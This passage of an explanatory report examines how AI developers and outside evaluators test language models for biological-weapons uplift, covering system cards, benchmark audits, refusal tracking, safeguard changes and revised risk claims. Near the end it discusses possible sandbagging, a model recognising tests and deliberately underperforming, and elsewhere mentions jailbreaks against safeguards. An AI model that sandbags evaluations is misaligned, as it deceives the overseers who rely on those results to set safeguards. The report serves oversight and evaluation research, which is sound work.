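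Anthropic also ran the campaign on just one early snapshot, and the finished model may have been better or worse at long projects. For the automated tests, it took the best score from several snapshots to estimate the most the model could do. Anthropic describes what the models delivered in the campaign but does not report whether any of the proteins bound GDF-8, so the runs compare the models more on completing a project than on designing good proteins.

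Anthropic also writes that Opus 5 several times spent hours debugging a system for checking results that did not yet exist, then ran out of time. Opus 5 fell slightly behind Mythos 5 on the RNA task when both had a day to improve on earlier graded attempts. Anthropic acknowledges that the protein-design experiments "have not been implemented at scale". Together with the campaign, these findings are decent evidence that an early version of Opus 5 often got stuck on long, unsupervised work, but weaker evidence that the released model would be less useful than Mythos 5 to a team developing a novel weapon.

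In the release post, Anthropic presents much the same habit as a strength. It describes Opus 5 as "much stronger at verifying its work and iterating carefully until it succeeds", and quotes a genomics customer who found that it "stays on track through long multi-step analyses". Both accounts may be right. Careful checking helps when a task has a clear answer, and Anthropic says in the card that Opus 5 excels at well-defined tasks with easily verified results. But a team could use this strength by dividing a long project into such tasks.

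The CB-2 threshold also concerns what a well-resourced team could accomplish using the model, whereas the campaign tested the model alone. Such a team might lack the specialist judgement to recognise a poor research plan, but it wouldn't need special training to notice that a program had produced no output for eight hours. It could also try again. If Opus 5 finished only one campaign in five, ten independent attempts would give about an 89 per cent chance of at least one success. A team with millions of dollars could easily afford the $100,000 this would cost at $10,000 per attempt, but it would still have to tell a good result from a bad one.

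### How the conclusion affected the testing

Anthropic held no uplift trials or expert red-teaming sessions for Opus 5 because, it said, the model does not push the capability frontier beyond Mythos 5. This is also the conclusion of the biological assessment. The reasoning isn't strictly circular, because Anthropic had other evidence from the automated tests and the long runs, but it used the conclusion to justify skipping the tests most likely to show whether that conclusion was wrong.

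Anthropic had more reason to skip these tests for Opus 4.8 in May, because that model had done no better overall than Mythos Preview on the automated biology tests. For Opus 5, the automated tests did not settle how it ranked against Mythos 5. Having biologists supervise each model could have shown whether a person can stop Opus 5 from endlessly checking its work, and how much of Mythos 5's advantage would then remain.

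Later testing suggests what Anthropic could have learned about Opus 5. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an exercise from the Mythos 5.2 card in which expert teams wrote research reports with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days. The equivalent estimate for Opus 5.5, the successor to Opus 5, was 8.4 days. No report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. These estimates of time saved are subjective, but they measure what specialists get from a model, and Anthropic did not collect them for Opus 5.

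### Anthropic's grounds

Anthropic had reasons to think that a mistake in the ranking would not be disastrous. It already treated Opus 5 as having reached CB-1, the threshold for help with known weapons. It therefore applied real-time classifiers, controls on who can get exemptions from them, a bug bounty, plans for responding to new ways to bypass the safeguards, and security against theft of the model's weights. With these protections in place, it matters less exactly how far above CB-1 a model is. Anthropic judged the remaining catastrophic risk "low but still not negligible".

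The company also expects AI models to pose the greatest biological risk in long, autonomous research. If that is right, it was reasonable to give more weight to a day-long project than to a set of virology questions. Anthropic adds that short tests with carefully tuned prompts may miss gains in research productivity, and that even experienced scientists find it hard to get the most out of a model. This is a good argument for long tests, and also for running more than three of them and including scientists.

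Opus 5 might still have been below CB-2 even if it had equalled Mythos 5, because Anthropic had placed Mythos 5 below that threshold too, though with less confidence than usual. How the two models ranked mattered more for the choice of safeguards. Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, had much stricter biology classifiers than Opus 4.8. In the card's summary, Anthropic says that Opus 5 does not exceed the chemical and biological risk of Mythos 5 and that the company "therefore" applied the same protections as for Opus 4.8.

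The claim that Opus 5's risk does not exceed that of Mythos 5 does not, as written, justify lighter safeguards, because the two models could be equally risky. In that case, the natural choice would be Fable 5's safeguards. To support lighter ones, Anthropic needed to show that Opus 5 was weaker than Mythos 5 by enough to matter. The automated tests do not show this, so the case for lighter safeguards depends largely on the long tasks.

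### Outside tests and criticism

LatchBio, a company that sells data-analysis software to biology laboratories, tested Opus 5 soon after the launch. It gains commercially if laboratories trust AI with their data and if developers adopt its benchmarks, one of which Anthropic uses in the Opus 5 card. LatchBio's *How Good is Opus 5 at Biology?* draws on 4,674 runs and compares the model with Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but not with Mythos 5, so it can't settle how Opus 5 ranks against Mythos 5.

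The tests support Anthropic's account of the gains over Opus 4.8. Opus 5 beat its predecessor on six of seven benchmarks, mostly by 8 to 16 points, and did worse only at analysing epigenomic data (data on the chemical marks that control genes). It also beat Sol at interpreting genetic variants, at preclinical drug research and at tracking pathogens through their genomes.

LatchBio also saw the stalling. On one benchmark of long tasks, 9 per cent of Opus 5's runs lasted more than three hours, compared with 1 per cent for Opus 4.8. In three runs the model reached the six-hour limit while waiting for a background job that never returned a result. On another problem, one attempt reached the right answer in 24 minutes, while a second spent 103 minutes on further checks and got it wrong. LatchBio tested the released model, so these results are some evidence that the weakness Anthropic saw in its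 early snapshot persisted.

But stalling explains little of Opus 5's deficit on LatchBio's hardest long tasks, which involve mapping gene activity within tissue. Opus 5 solved 25.0 per cent of them and Sol solved 38.9 per cent. When LatchBio excluded the runs in which Opus 5 gave no answer, its score rose only to 27.8 per cent. Opus 4.8, the model it replaced, had solved 11.1 per cent, so even with the stalls Opus 5 was more than twice as successful on one measure of the long work that worries Anthropic most.

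In *Claude Opus 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepted part of Anthropic's account. He thought Opus 5 lacked some of what makes Mythos 5 dangerous, probably because it is smaller. He also thought Opus 5's slight lead in virology made sense, because virology seems to consist of separate steps that don't need a very large model. But he asked why Fable 5 should need strict biology classifiers if Opus 5 did not.

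Mowshowitz rejected the explanation based on the failed runs, saying "I'm not buying it". He argued that a capable user would notice the wasted time, give better instructions and try again, and that Opus 5's lower price and higher speed would help make up for its faults. He also suspected that Anthropic had set the effort level too high, but the model failed at both settings Anthropic tried, which counts somewhat against this. His main objection, that a capable user would step in, is stronger because nobody supervised either run. However, supervision may not fix poor research judgement as easily as it fixes a stalled program, and Mowshowitz offered no experiment to show that it does.

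### Opus 5.5 and the stricter safeguards

On 22 September Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and wrote in the system card that the model "differed only modestly" from Mythos 5.1, by then the comparison model. It again judged the new model to be below the CB-2 threshold, because Opus 5.5 shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below it. Unlike with Opus 5, Anthropic applied the expanded biological safeguards that it used for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

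| | Opus 5, July | Opus 5.5, September |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison model | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
| Finding | Level or slightly better on automated tests, weaker on long research | Only modest differences across all the tests |
| CB-1 | Treated as reached | Treated as reached |
| CB-2 | Not reached | Not reached |
| Biological safeguards | Same level as Opus 4.8 | Same as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 |

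Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifiers in August, which made the stricter safeguards less of a burden for users. Extending those safeguards to an everyday model would therefore have annoyed far more customers in July than in September.

Anthropic may also have become more cautious. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as the company's first release since it called for "pacing the frontier". Mythos 5.1 was also newer than Mythos 5, so a model close to it may have been more capable than one close to Mythos 5.

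Outside testing is a less likely explanation. The announcement names METR among the model's external evaluators, but METR (2026) examined whether Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research and did not assess biology.

The September decision shows that a model can fall below CB-2, be no great advance on the company's strongest model, and still warrant that model's biological safeguards. It doesn't prove that the July decision was wrong, but by the same standard Opus 5's automated scores would also have supported the stricter safeguards. Opus 5 was set apart by evidence that it was clearly weaker on long research tasks, and Anthropic had little of it.

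### The July sentence

The sentence in the July post accurately summarised Anthropic's overall judgement. The next sentence names Mythos 5 as the stronger model, so readers can tell which frontier the company meant. A few paragraphs later, Anthropic says that Opus 5 has important limitations on long autonomous projects. Nothing in the card or in LatchBio's results shows that Opus 5 was better than Mythos 5 at these projects.

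But the post omits the near tie on the automated tests and makes the ranking sound better supported than it was. It says that Anthropic found Opus 5 behind Mythos 5 in "rigorous evaluations conducted alongside private-sector and government partners". In biology, the automated tests that Anthropic developed with outside companies mostly put Opus 5 level with Mythos 5 or slightly ahead. The main exception was the RNA task that included earlier attempts to build on. The UK AI Security Institute's tests in the card cover cybersecurity and alignment. Anthropic ran the protein-design campaigns itself. The post does not mention these campaigns or the absence of human trials.

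The post also leaves out that Anthropic was treating Opus 5 as having reached CB-1. Anthropic had treated Opus 4.8 the same way, so this was not an advance. But a customer who read only that Opus 5 "does not advance the frontier" would not have learned how high Anthropic already considered the risk.

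## How outsiders check the claims after release

Mowshowitz checked Anthropic's account of Opus 5 by rereading the company's evidence, and LatchBio checked it by testing the released model. Other evaluators get early access from the developer and publish what they find.

The easiest check is to read the published evidence. A reader with a system card and enough expertise can spot a missing baseline or a conclusion that the results don't support, but has to take the scores on trust. Testing the released model requires an account, a computing budget and good questions. It shows how the product behaves for customers, but refusals hide much of what the model could do. To measure dangerous abilities, an evaluator usually needs versions with the safeguards off, often before launch, and only the developer can provide them.

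### Reading the system card

When OpenAI launched o1-preview in September 2024, it wrote that the model could not give novices "meaningfully improved assistance" in making a chemical or biological weapon. OpenAI had already found that the model helped trained experts plan an attack significantly more than Google search did, and had raised the model's risk rating from low to medium. If it had found that the model could also help novices, the rating would have been high, and OpenAI's rules would have required extra safeguards before release.

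The researcher Luca Righetti reviewed the evidence soon afterwards on the blog Planned Obsolescence. OpenAI was still developing a laboratory test, so it had relied on three multiple-choice tests. Righetti argued that these tests could support the claim only if they were clearly easier than coaching a novice through laboratory work and the model clearly failed them.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | Human experts |
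|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | 57% | 81% | About 79%, with internet access |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 66.7% | 69.1% (near-final version) | Not reported |
| Cloning Scenarios | 39.4% | 39.4% (near-final version) | About 60%, with specialised software |

On ProtocolQA, the model did about as well as experts who could search the web. The experts' score comes from the paper that introduced the test, but OpenAI did not compare the two in its card. On the tacit knowledge test, OpenAI wrote that o1-preview "non-trivially outperformed" GPT-4o, although the published gain was only 2.4 points. The finished model may have done better, but OpenAI did not report its score.

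Only Cloning Scenarios showed a clear gap between the model and the experts. It has just 41 questions, and its makers designed it to measure usefulness to professional biologists, not danger. The experts also had DNA software that the model lacked. Righetti thought such tools might raise the model's score, but a pilot study by the US AI Safety Institute found they had "no clear effect" on this test.

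Righetti concluded that the tests could not show whether o1-preview met OpenAI's definition of High, not that the model was dangerous. He also credited OpenAI with publishing enough for an outsider to find these problems, which other companies often did not do.

OpenAI has since added expert scores to its cards and changed how it handles unclear evidence. When it launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it said it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could give meaningful help of this kind, but treated the model as High anyway. It had given o1-preview the lower rating on evidence that Righetti considered inconclusive.

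### Eight developers compared

Ho and Berg extended this kind of check to eight developers in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, which the research group Epoch AI published in June 2025. They found no sign that xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had released any information on whether they tested for biological risk. Anthropic had reported ten biological evaluations for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI had reported four for o3 and o4-mini.

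Automatically graded question sets made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. These tests are the easiest to compare across companies, but models already scored close to the maximum on most public ones. Ho and Berg considered a low score good evidence that a model adds little risk, but found a high score much harder to interpret because the questions leave out so much of real laboratory work.

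Many of the remaining evaluations came with too little detail to judge. In Anthropic's planning trial for Opus 4, for example, the baseline score with only internet access was 25 per cent, and the company's threshold for significant additional risk appeared to be five times the baseline, which would be 125 per cent. The scale may have gone above 100, but Anthropic did not give its range. Ho and Berg accepted that publishing some details could help attackers, but that could hardly be why Anthropic left out the range.

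They concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that AI could help amateurs make bioweapons, but did not rule it out either. They therefore thought Anthropic was largely justified in applying stricter safeguards to Opus 4 as a precaution.

Developers and researchers have since filled some of the gaps. xAI published virology scores later in 2025. Ho and Berg had also pointed out that developers' evaluations did not include laboratory trials, and Hong and colleagues began their own that same month.

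### The October 2025 audit

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti made a more systematic check in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025). They compared each chemical and biological benchmark in the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a reporting checklist. They chose companies that already disclosed a comparatively large amount, so the results probably make the industry look better than it was.

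For most of the benchmarks, two analysts independently judged whether the report satisfied each checklist item fully, partly or not at all, and wrote down their reasons. All three authors then discussed the disagreements and settled a few by majority vote. Before finishing, they sent their judgements to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections.

At least one report satisfied 16 of the 23 items fully or partly, but only eight of them fully. Descriptions of individual tests met fewer items. OpenAI's description of ProtocolQA at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable items, and its description of a set of long-form questions met 8 of 22. Anthropic's description of its best-documented test met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19.

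None of the reports gave an example question, full details of elicitation, or a specific result that would have proved its conclusion wrong. For a claim of no appreciable lift, the last omission is probably the most serious, because a reader can't tell whether any score would have led the developer to make a different claim.

All three developers used a version of the virology test VCT, and each could have learned from the others' reports. Only Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals, but it left out the human scores that OpenAI and Anthropic reported.

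Google DeepMind had compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models, which showed it was somewhat better than its predecessors. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. On the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), this comparison unfairly favors the model because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

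The audit also describes a comparison that looked reassuring because of the test's format. OpenAI had reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59 per cent on VCT, but OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. SecureBio, which created the test, recommends a much harder version that asks for all the correct answers. When SecureBio tested both models that way, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent.

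A developer could have used the first pair of scores to claim that o3 brought no lift in virology. SecureBio's recommendation came out after the o3 report, so OpenAI could not have followed it. A careful reader of the report might have suspected that the easier format obscured a difference, but finding the 9-point gap required new tests of both models.

OpenAI has since given numerical thresholds for several tests, which brings it closer to stating what would change its conclusions. Other gaps remain, such as the missing margins of error in the GPT-Rosalind-5.5 card. The audit covered only benchmarks, not human trials or red-teaming. It also measured disclosure, so a developer could satisfy the whole checklist by describing a poor test well.

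### SecureBio's early tests of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI gave SecureBio access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, 22 days before the public launch. SecureBio sent preliminary findings on 30 October, received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. It tested several versions of the same underlying model. One ran without the filters that screen biology requests, and another, which OpenAI has not released, had no biological safeguards.

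SecureBio's main scores come from the version with the filters off. It scored about 61 per cent on VCT, three points above GPT-6 Astra, but scored below Astra on molecular biology and World-Class Biology. It did equally well on an updated VCT that is harder to pass by shortcuts, so the virology result is less likely to have come from clever guessing.

SecureBio summarised the results as "mixed changes relative to earlier models rather than a distinct step change". The scores support this, and the three-point gain on VCT is small enough to be chance. But "distinct step change" is no more precise than "appreciable lift", and it describes only the change from earlier models, not how capable the model is. SecureBio adds that the model far exceeded the median expert on all its knowledge tests.

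SecureBio's most consequential finding was that, in one test, an early version with the filters off refused far fewer hazardous requests than previous models had. OpenAI supplied a corrected version after SecureBio reported the problem.

### OpenAI's wording for the same model

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on launch day, 17 November. It has separate sections for tests of the High level, tests of the Critical level and "additional informational assessments". In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes its conclusion that both GPT-6.2 models "meet" the High threshold for biological and chemical capabilities. Mowshowitz also reports that results on the High-level tests fell slightly, while those on the Critical-level tests rose a little overall.

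OpenAI and SecureBio therefore found much the same thing, but SecureBio's summary describes how the model had changed, while OpenAI's describes the level it had reached. Readers might underestimate the model if they saw only SecureBio's summary, and they couldn't learn from OpenAI's alone whether it had improved. None of the seven highlights that Mowshowitz lists from the start of the card concerns biological capability.

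OpenAI's language has also become firmer. In July, it wrote that it was "treating" the three GPT-5.6 models as High. In November, it wrote that it had "determined" that the GPT-6.2 models meet the threshold, which is closer to a finding than a precaution.

SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* reached much more striking conclusions about an earlier OpenAI model, the flagship released to selected organisations in June 2026. Sol outscored every individual human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests, and on three of them it also beat every model SecureBio had previously tested. Its largest gain over GPT-5.5 was about nine points, on World-Class Biology.

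| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| First release | 26 June 2026, limited | 17 November 2026 |
| VCT | About 54% | About 61% |
| Molecular biology | About 60% | Lower than GPT-6 Astra |
| World-Class Biology | About 68% | Lower than GPT-6 Astra |
| Rebuilding published biological AI tools | 82% of the original performance, on average | 78% to 107%, depending on the task |
| OpenAI's designation | High | High |

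SecureBio's specialists also questioned a version of Sol without safeguards. They found that it provided "meaningful expert uplift on dual-use tasks", though it still needed human input because its judgement was limited. This finding was the specialists' own assessment, not the result of a controlled trial, but none of the knowledge tests could have produced it.

Both models received the same designation from OpenAI, although Sol set records and GPT-6.2 Astra's results were mixed.

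The VCT score rose by about seven points in less than five months, from Sol to GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, though some of the rise may reflect differences in how SecureBio ran the tests. SecureBio's phrase is accurate for the most recent release but does not cover the total rise.

Outsiders can also compare models from different companies, which developers rarely do. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are at the top of SecureBio's chart of VCT scores, far above the experts' score of 21.6 per cent. A customer choosing between the two may find this more useful than either company's comparison with its own earlier models. But SecureBio tests only biology, so its results do not check the chemical half of OpenAI's joint designation.

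### Refusals that change after launch

A system card describes a product's refusals only as they were at publication. If the developer later adjusts the filters, as Anthropic did for Fable 5 in August, customers may get more or less help with biology than the card suggests.

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test that can track such changes. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote its 542 prompts. A model should refuse 398 of them for general users, either because the subject is among the most dangerous in biology or because only verified researchers should have access to it. The other 144 are harmless or borderline but acceptable, and a model should answer them. The test reports the two groups separately, so a model can't get a good result by refusing everything.

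On this test, Sol refused 66 per cent of the high-risk prompts, while SecureBio reports that the best models refuse over 90 per cent. Sol answered 99 per cent of the safe prompts. It therefore combined high scores for biological knowledge with comparatively permissive safeguards, at least during its limited release.

SecureBio now runs the test regularly on models from ten developers. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) covers the first month of results, from early October to early November. Performance stayed steady for most models but changed noticeably for two.

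Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3 per cent of the 144 safe prompts on 29 October and 56.7 per cent on 5 November, an increase of about 28 prompts. It still refused about 99 per cent of the high-risk prompts. Anthropic explained a few days later, in the card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, that it had continued to reduce false positives in its classifiers. Opus 5.5 had launched in September with much stricter biology safeguards than Opus 5, so a scientist who relied on the launch documents would expect more refusals than the product now gives.

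Grok 4.7, by contrast, became less likely to refuse the high-risk prompts. It refused 88.5 per cent of them in early October and about 80 per cent a month later, so roughly 34 more of the 398 got past its safeguards. While preparing the original paper, the researchers also saw the refusal rate of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rise from 46 to 74 per cent.

In all three cases, SecureBio traced the change to automatic blocks outside the model, which suggests that the developers had altered their filters. None of the three shifts is evidence that a model's knowledge of biology had changed.

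Repeated testing is also necessary because the same model can respond differently to the same prompt on different days. Several low scores in a row point to a real change, while a single one may only reflect this variation. BioTIER asks its questions directly, so even a steady score does not measure how well the safeguards withstand a jailbreak, a deliberate attempt to get round them. In an earlier report on unreleased OpenAI models, SecureBio found that the models regularly steered dual-use questions towards safer answers. However, it had not systematically tested them against jailbreaks and remained uncertain whether a highly motivated user could succeed.

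### Access, secrecy and independence

Better safeguards make capability harder to test from outside. Opus 5.5 refuses about 99 per cent of BioTIER's high-risk prompts, so an evaluator with an ordinary account can learn very little about the model's capability on those subjects. LatchBio largely avoided this difficulty with Opus 5 because its benchmarks consist of legitimate data analysis, but that also limits what can be concluded from its results about weapons.

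Developers have good reasons for withholding some of their evidence. OpenAI published the overall verdict of the two pandemic experts who tested GPT-6.2 Astra, but not their findings. Turner quotes OpenAI's explanation that publication "could itself pose a safety risk by drawing attention to harmful biological insights". This is reasonable, since a list of such insights would be useful to an attacker, but the public has to rely on the judgement of two people OpenAI chose.

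An independent reviewer could reduce that problem by examining the secret material and confirming that the developer has described it fairly. In their audit, Reed and colleagues could count an item as satisfied if the developer said it had left out a detail for security reasons and an outside party vouched for it. Secrecy is harder to defend for ordinary facts such as the number of questions, the number of attempts or the margin of error.

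Evaluators also depend on the companies they evaluate. OpenAI decided when SecureBio could start work on GPT-6.2 Astra and which versions it would receive. SecureBio had a week to finish after the updated versions arrived, which is enough time to rerun existing tests but not to run a human trial like the eight-week one by Hong and colleagues. An evaluator that hopes to see the next model early has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer, and any payment gives it another. SecureBio ends its report on Sol by thanking OpenAI's Preparedness team for the opportunity and looking forward to more work with developers.

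SecureBio's record suggests that this dependence has not stopped it from publishing unfavorable findings. It reported Sol's unimpressive refusal rate and the safeguard problem in the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra. It accepted OpenAI's suggestions for getting the best performance from the models but kept control of its methods, and it reviewed the GPT-6.2 assessment against a published standard for independent evaluators. Ho and Berg argued in 2025 that outside tests may deserve more trust because developers have an incentive to test too little or underreport what they find. They also warned that a company may prefer to test its own models because that is simpler.

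The critics are not entirely independent of one another either. Righetti wrote the critique of o1-preview and co-wrote the October audit. Ho and Berg thank Righetti for comments, along with Seth Donoughe and Jasper Götting, the BioTIER paper's senior authors. Such overlap is normal in a small field and doesn't make any of them wrong, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between people who had never seen each other's work.

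Developers and outside evaluators often use the same tests, such as the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). SecureBio can catch a poor set-up or a misleading format when it runs VCT on a new model, as it did with o3. But if VCT is a poor guide to what an attacker needs, the developer's and the outside evaluator's results will be misleading in the same way.

### Whether the tests would catch a sudden jump

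In November 2026, Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 was below the CB-2 threshold, but he doubted that current tests would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance. Better access alone would not solve that problem.

This doubt is reasonable because most of the tests come from problems that specialists have already solved. A model that suddenly became able to find new lines of research might gain only a few points on them. Longer, more open-ended tests would be more likely to show the change. But OpenAI's laboratory simulation has no threshold of concern, so even a large rise in its scores would not automatically affect the model's designation.

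A model might also recognise that it is being tested and perform below its real ability, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had. Mowshowitz therefore worries about sandbagging in the biology results, where some scores fell slightly. He presents no direct evidence of it, and small falls are also common without sandbagging. He doubts that the GPT-6.2 models deserve the Critical designation in biology, but he is "not so confident that they don't".

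SecureBio's separate tests give some protection against mistakes in OpenAI's tests. They would give less protection against sandbagging, because a model that can recognise OpenAI's virology questions as a test could probably recognise SecureBio's too.

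## How developers revise their statements, and what the law requires

In February 2026 Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from its models' help with known biological and chemical weapons as "very low but not negligible". In August it changed the February rating to "low" because of a gap in its safeguards, not a new test score. For eleven months, including February, thousands of people had used its models without the filters the rating depended on.

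A developer may revise a published statement to correct an error or add new evidence. It may also move a capability threshold, reclassify a model, or change the safeguards without changing its claim about capability. These changes usually appear in different documents.

| What changes | Example | Where a reader would look |
|---|---|---|
| An error | A wrong account of training data in the Claude Opus 4.5 card | The card's changelog |
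| The evidence | OpenAI's September additions to the GPT-6 Astra card | A new version of the card, a risk report or a misuse report |
| A threshold | Anthropic's rewriting of CB-2 in May 2026 | The safety framework and its version history |
| A classification | xAI's August 2025 announcement about Grok 4 | A new card or an announcement |
| The safeguards | Anthropic's retrained biology classifiers for Fable 5 | A product announcement or the next risk report |

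A developer may revise a claim of no appreciable lift because new evidence shows it was wrong, or because a new threshold leads to a different conclusion from the same scores. It can also change a model's safeguards without changing its claim about what the model can do. When Anthropic relaxed Fable 5's classifiers in August 2026, for example, it repeated in the same post that the model could give a malicious actor significant uplift.

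Some evidence becomes available only after people have used a model for months. In September 2026 Anthropic published a report on misuse since the previous December. According to WDBO, an American radio station, the company described unnamed actors who had tried to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons. Such attempts show that some people want this kind of help, but they are weaker evidence of how much the models would have helped.

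Outside reviewers can also prompt revisions. METR examined the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and published two reviews, one of the text it had received and one that anticipated Anthropic's changes. METR recommended the first to readers. Readers can compare the two reviews to see what changed after the criticism.

### What a changelog records

Anthropic puts a changelog at the front of its system cards. The one for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, has entries for three dates. In the first, Anthropic corrected a statement about ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning test. It had written that it trained the model only on the test's public training set, but it had used a reshuffled mixture of both public sets. The same entry adds a section on another test. Later entries fix a repeated "of" and add a paragraph on training practice.

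The changelog for Opus 4.8 has one entry, from June 2026, in which Anthropic replaced "a 1M token limit" with "an unlimited token budget" for one test. The correction affects any comparison with a model tested under a 1M token limit, because a model with no limit may score higher.

Anthropic (2026) also used the changelog for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to record a change in the product. Within days of the launch, it altered the safeguards that stop people from using Fable 5 to develop rival AI models, and it listed each passage of the card that it rewrote as a result.

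Only two entries in these three changelogs concern biological testing. One corrects a figure number in the virology section of the Opus 4.5 card, and the other credits an outside organisation for its part in a virology test of Mythos 5. Neither changes a score or a conclusion. Anthropic may have found nothing else to correct, but a changelog covers only edits to its own document. If the company revises its view of a model in a later risk report, the old card can stay unchanged.

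Most entries also describe an edit without quoting the earlier text. For most versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, however, Anthropic posts a marked-up comparison with the previous version, showing every changed word.

### From lacking the capability to containing it

In the largest revision of the past two years, developers changed their whole argument for safety. Stein-Perlman (2025) observed in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* that companies had relied until May 2025 on the argument that their models lacked dangerous abilities. By the end of August, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all switched to arguing that safeguards keep their strongest models safe even if those models have such abilities.

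Anthropic was the first developer to revise its position, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had released every earlier model under its second safety level, ASL-2. It released Opus 4 under ASL-3, which requires stronger protection against misuse and theft, because it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for that protection. The company did not say that the model had definitely reached the capability threshold for ASL-3.

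The results of Anthropic's planning trial fit that decision. Its February 2026 risk report gives the internet-only group's average score as 25 per cent. People using Opus 4 scored 63 per cent, plus or minus 13 points, or 2.53 times as much. The ASL-3 threshold was 2.8 times, or 70 per cent. Opus 4 fell short of this, but the upper end of its range, 76 per cent, was above it. People using the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42 per cent, plus or minus 11 points, so even the upper end of that range, 53 per cent, was well below the threshold. Anthropic kept Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.

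This simple comparison leaves out the uncertainty in the internet-only score, but it shows a developer treating uncertainty as a reason for caution. A company that looked only at the central estimate could have declared Opus 4 below the threshold.

OpenAI announced its change in advance. In June 2025 its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company expected some successors of its o3 model to reach its High classification in biology. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk of aiding* that Heidecke was more worried about people replicating known threats than about entirely new ones. He also said that tests for this kind of misuse would need "near perfection". OpenAI made its first High classification in biology a month later, for ChatGPT agent, and treated GPT-5 the same way in August.

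Google DeepMind followed in August with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of its model that spends longer on each problem. The company said the model might have dangerous chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities. xAI released Grok 4 in July but announced only in August, after customers had been using it for weeks, that the model had dangerous capabilities and needed safeguards.

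The timing does not prove that all four companies' models became dangerous that summer. Stein-Perlman argued that the companies had never properly shown that the previous generation, including o3-pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, lacked dangerous capabilities. On that view, part of the change was that developers stopped claiming to have ruled out capabilities that their tests could not rule out.

To support the new argument, a developer needs different evidence, showing that users can't get round the safeguards and that thieves can't take the model's weights and run the model without those safeguards. Stein-Perlman thought that Anthropic and OpenAI had published decent evidence on the first point. Google DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing about its safeguards, and xAI had said it used "filters" without explaining what they were. He was more sceptical about protection against theft, and considered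 xAI's claim to be secure against determined criminals very implausible.

Developers can also revise the standard their safeguards must meet. On 14 May 2025, shortly before it released Opus 4, Anthropic changed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The company called this a minor revision. Stein-Perlman suspected that Anthropic could not meet the old standard, though he offered no direct evidence. He also pointed out that an outside attacker may be able to hack an insider's account.

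### Anthropic's verdicts on novel weapons

Since late 2025, Anthropic has judged each of its strongest models to be below its higher threshold, the one for novel weapons. Its confidence in these judgments has varied, and the threshold has also changed.

| Model | Date | What the threshold required | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Raising a second-tier state weapons programme to the first tier | Not crossed, but "less clear" than Anthropic would like |
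| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Significant help to actors such as expert-backed teams | Not met |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | The same | Not met |
| Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Standing in for scarce, world-leading experts (CB-2 as rewritten) | Not crossed, "a much less clear and obvious judgment" |
| Mythos 5.1 | By September 2026 | The same | Not crossed, "with some uncertainty" |
| Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | The same | Not crossed |

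Anthropic had doubts about the threshold from the start. In the Opus 4.5 card, it said it had little information about state weapons programmes and did not know how to work out the risk from a model's abilities. An expert trial had also found Opus 4.5 meaningfully more helpful than earlier models, although the protocols participants wrote still contained errors that would have made the protocols fail.

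Opus 4.6 had conflicting test results. It scored 0.603 on a set of creative biology questions on which people with PhDs averaged 0.14. But in a trial where experts used the model to work out a difficult virology protocol, their plans contained an average of 5.6 critical failures, and Anthropic's criterion for ruling out the threshold was an average of at least 1.8. Anthropic gave more weight to the trial and concluded that Opus 4.6 could not yet provide uplift to "already well-resourced actors" working on novel weapons.

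Mythos Preview was a much stronger model. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of its system card, reports that Anthropic thought the model had probably crossed CB-1, the threshold for known weapons. Anthropic judged that the model was below the higher threshold and later reached the same conclusion about Opus 4.8.

By June Anthropic had a very different view of its best model's abilities. In the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic wrote that the model could probably speed up expert teams developing novel biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". It added that the model might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. Mythos 5 stayed below CB-2 because it was weak at coming up with open-ended ideas and at recovering from critical errors.

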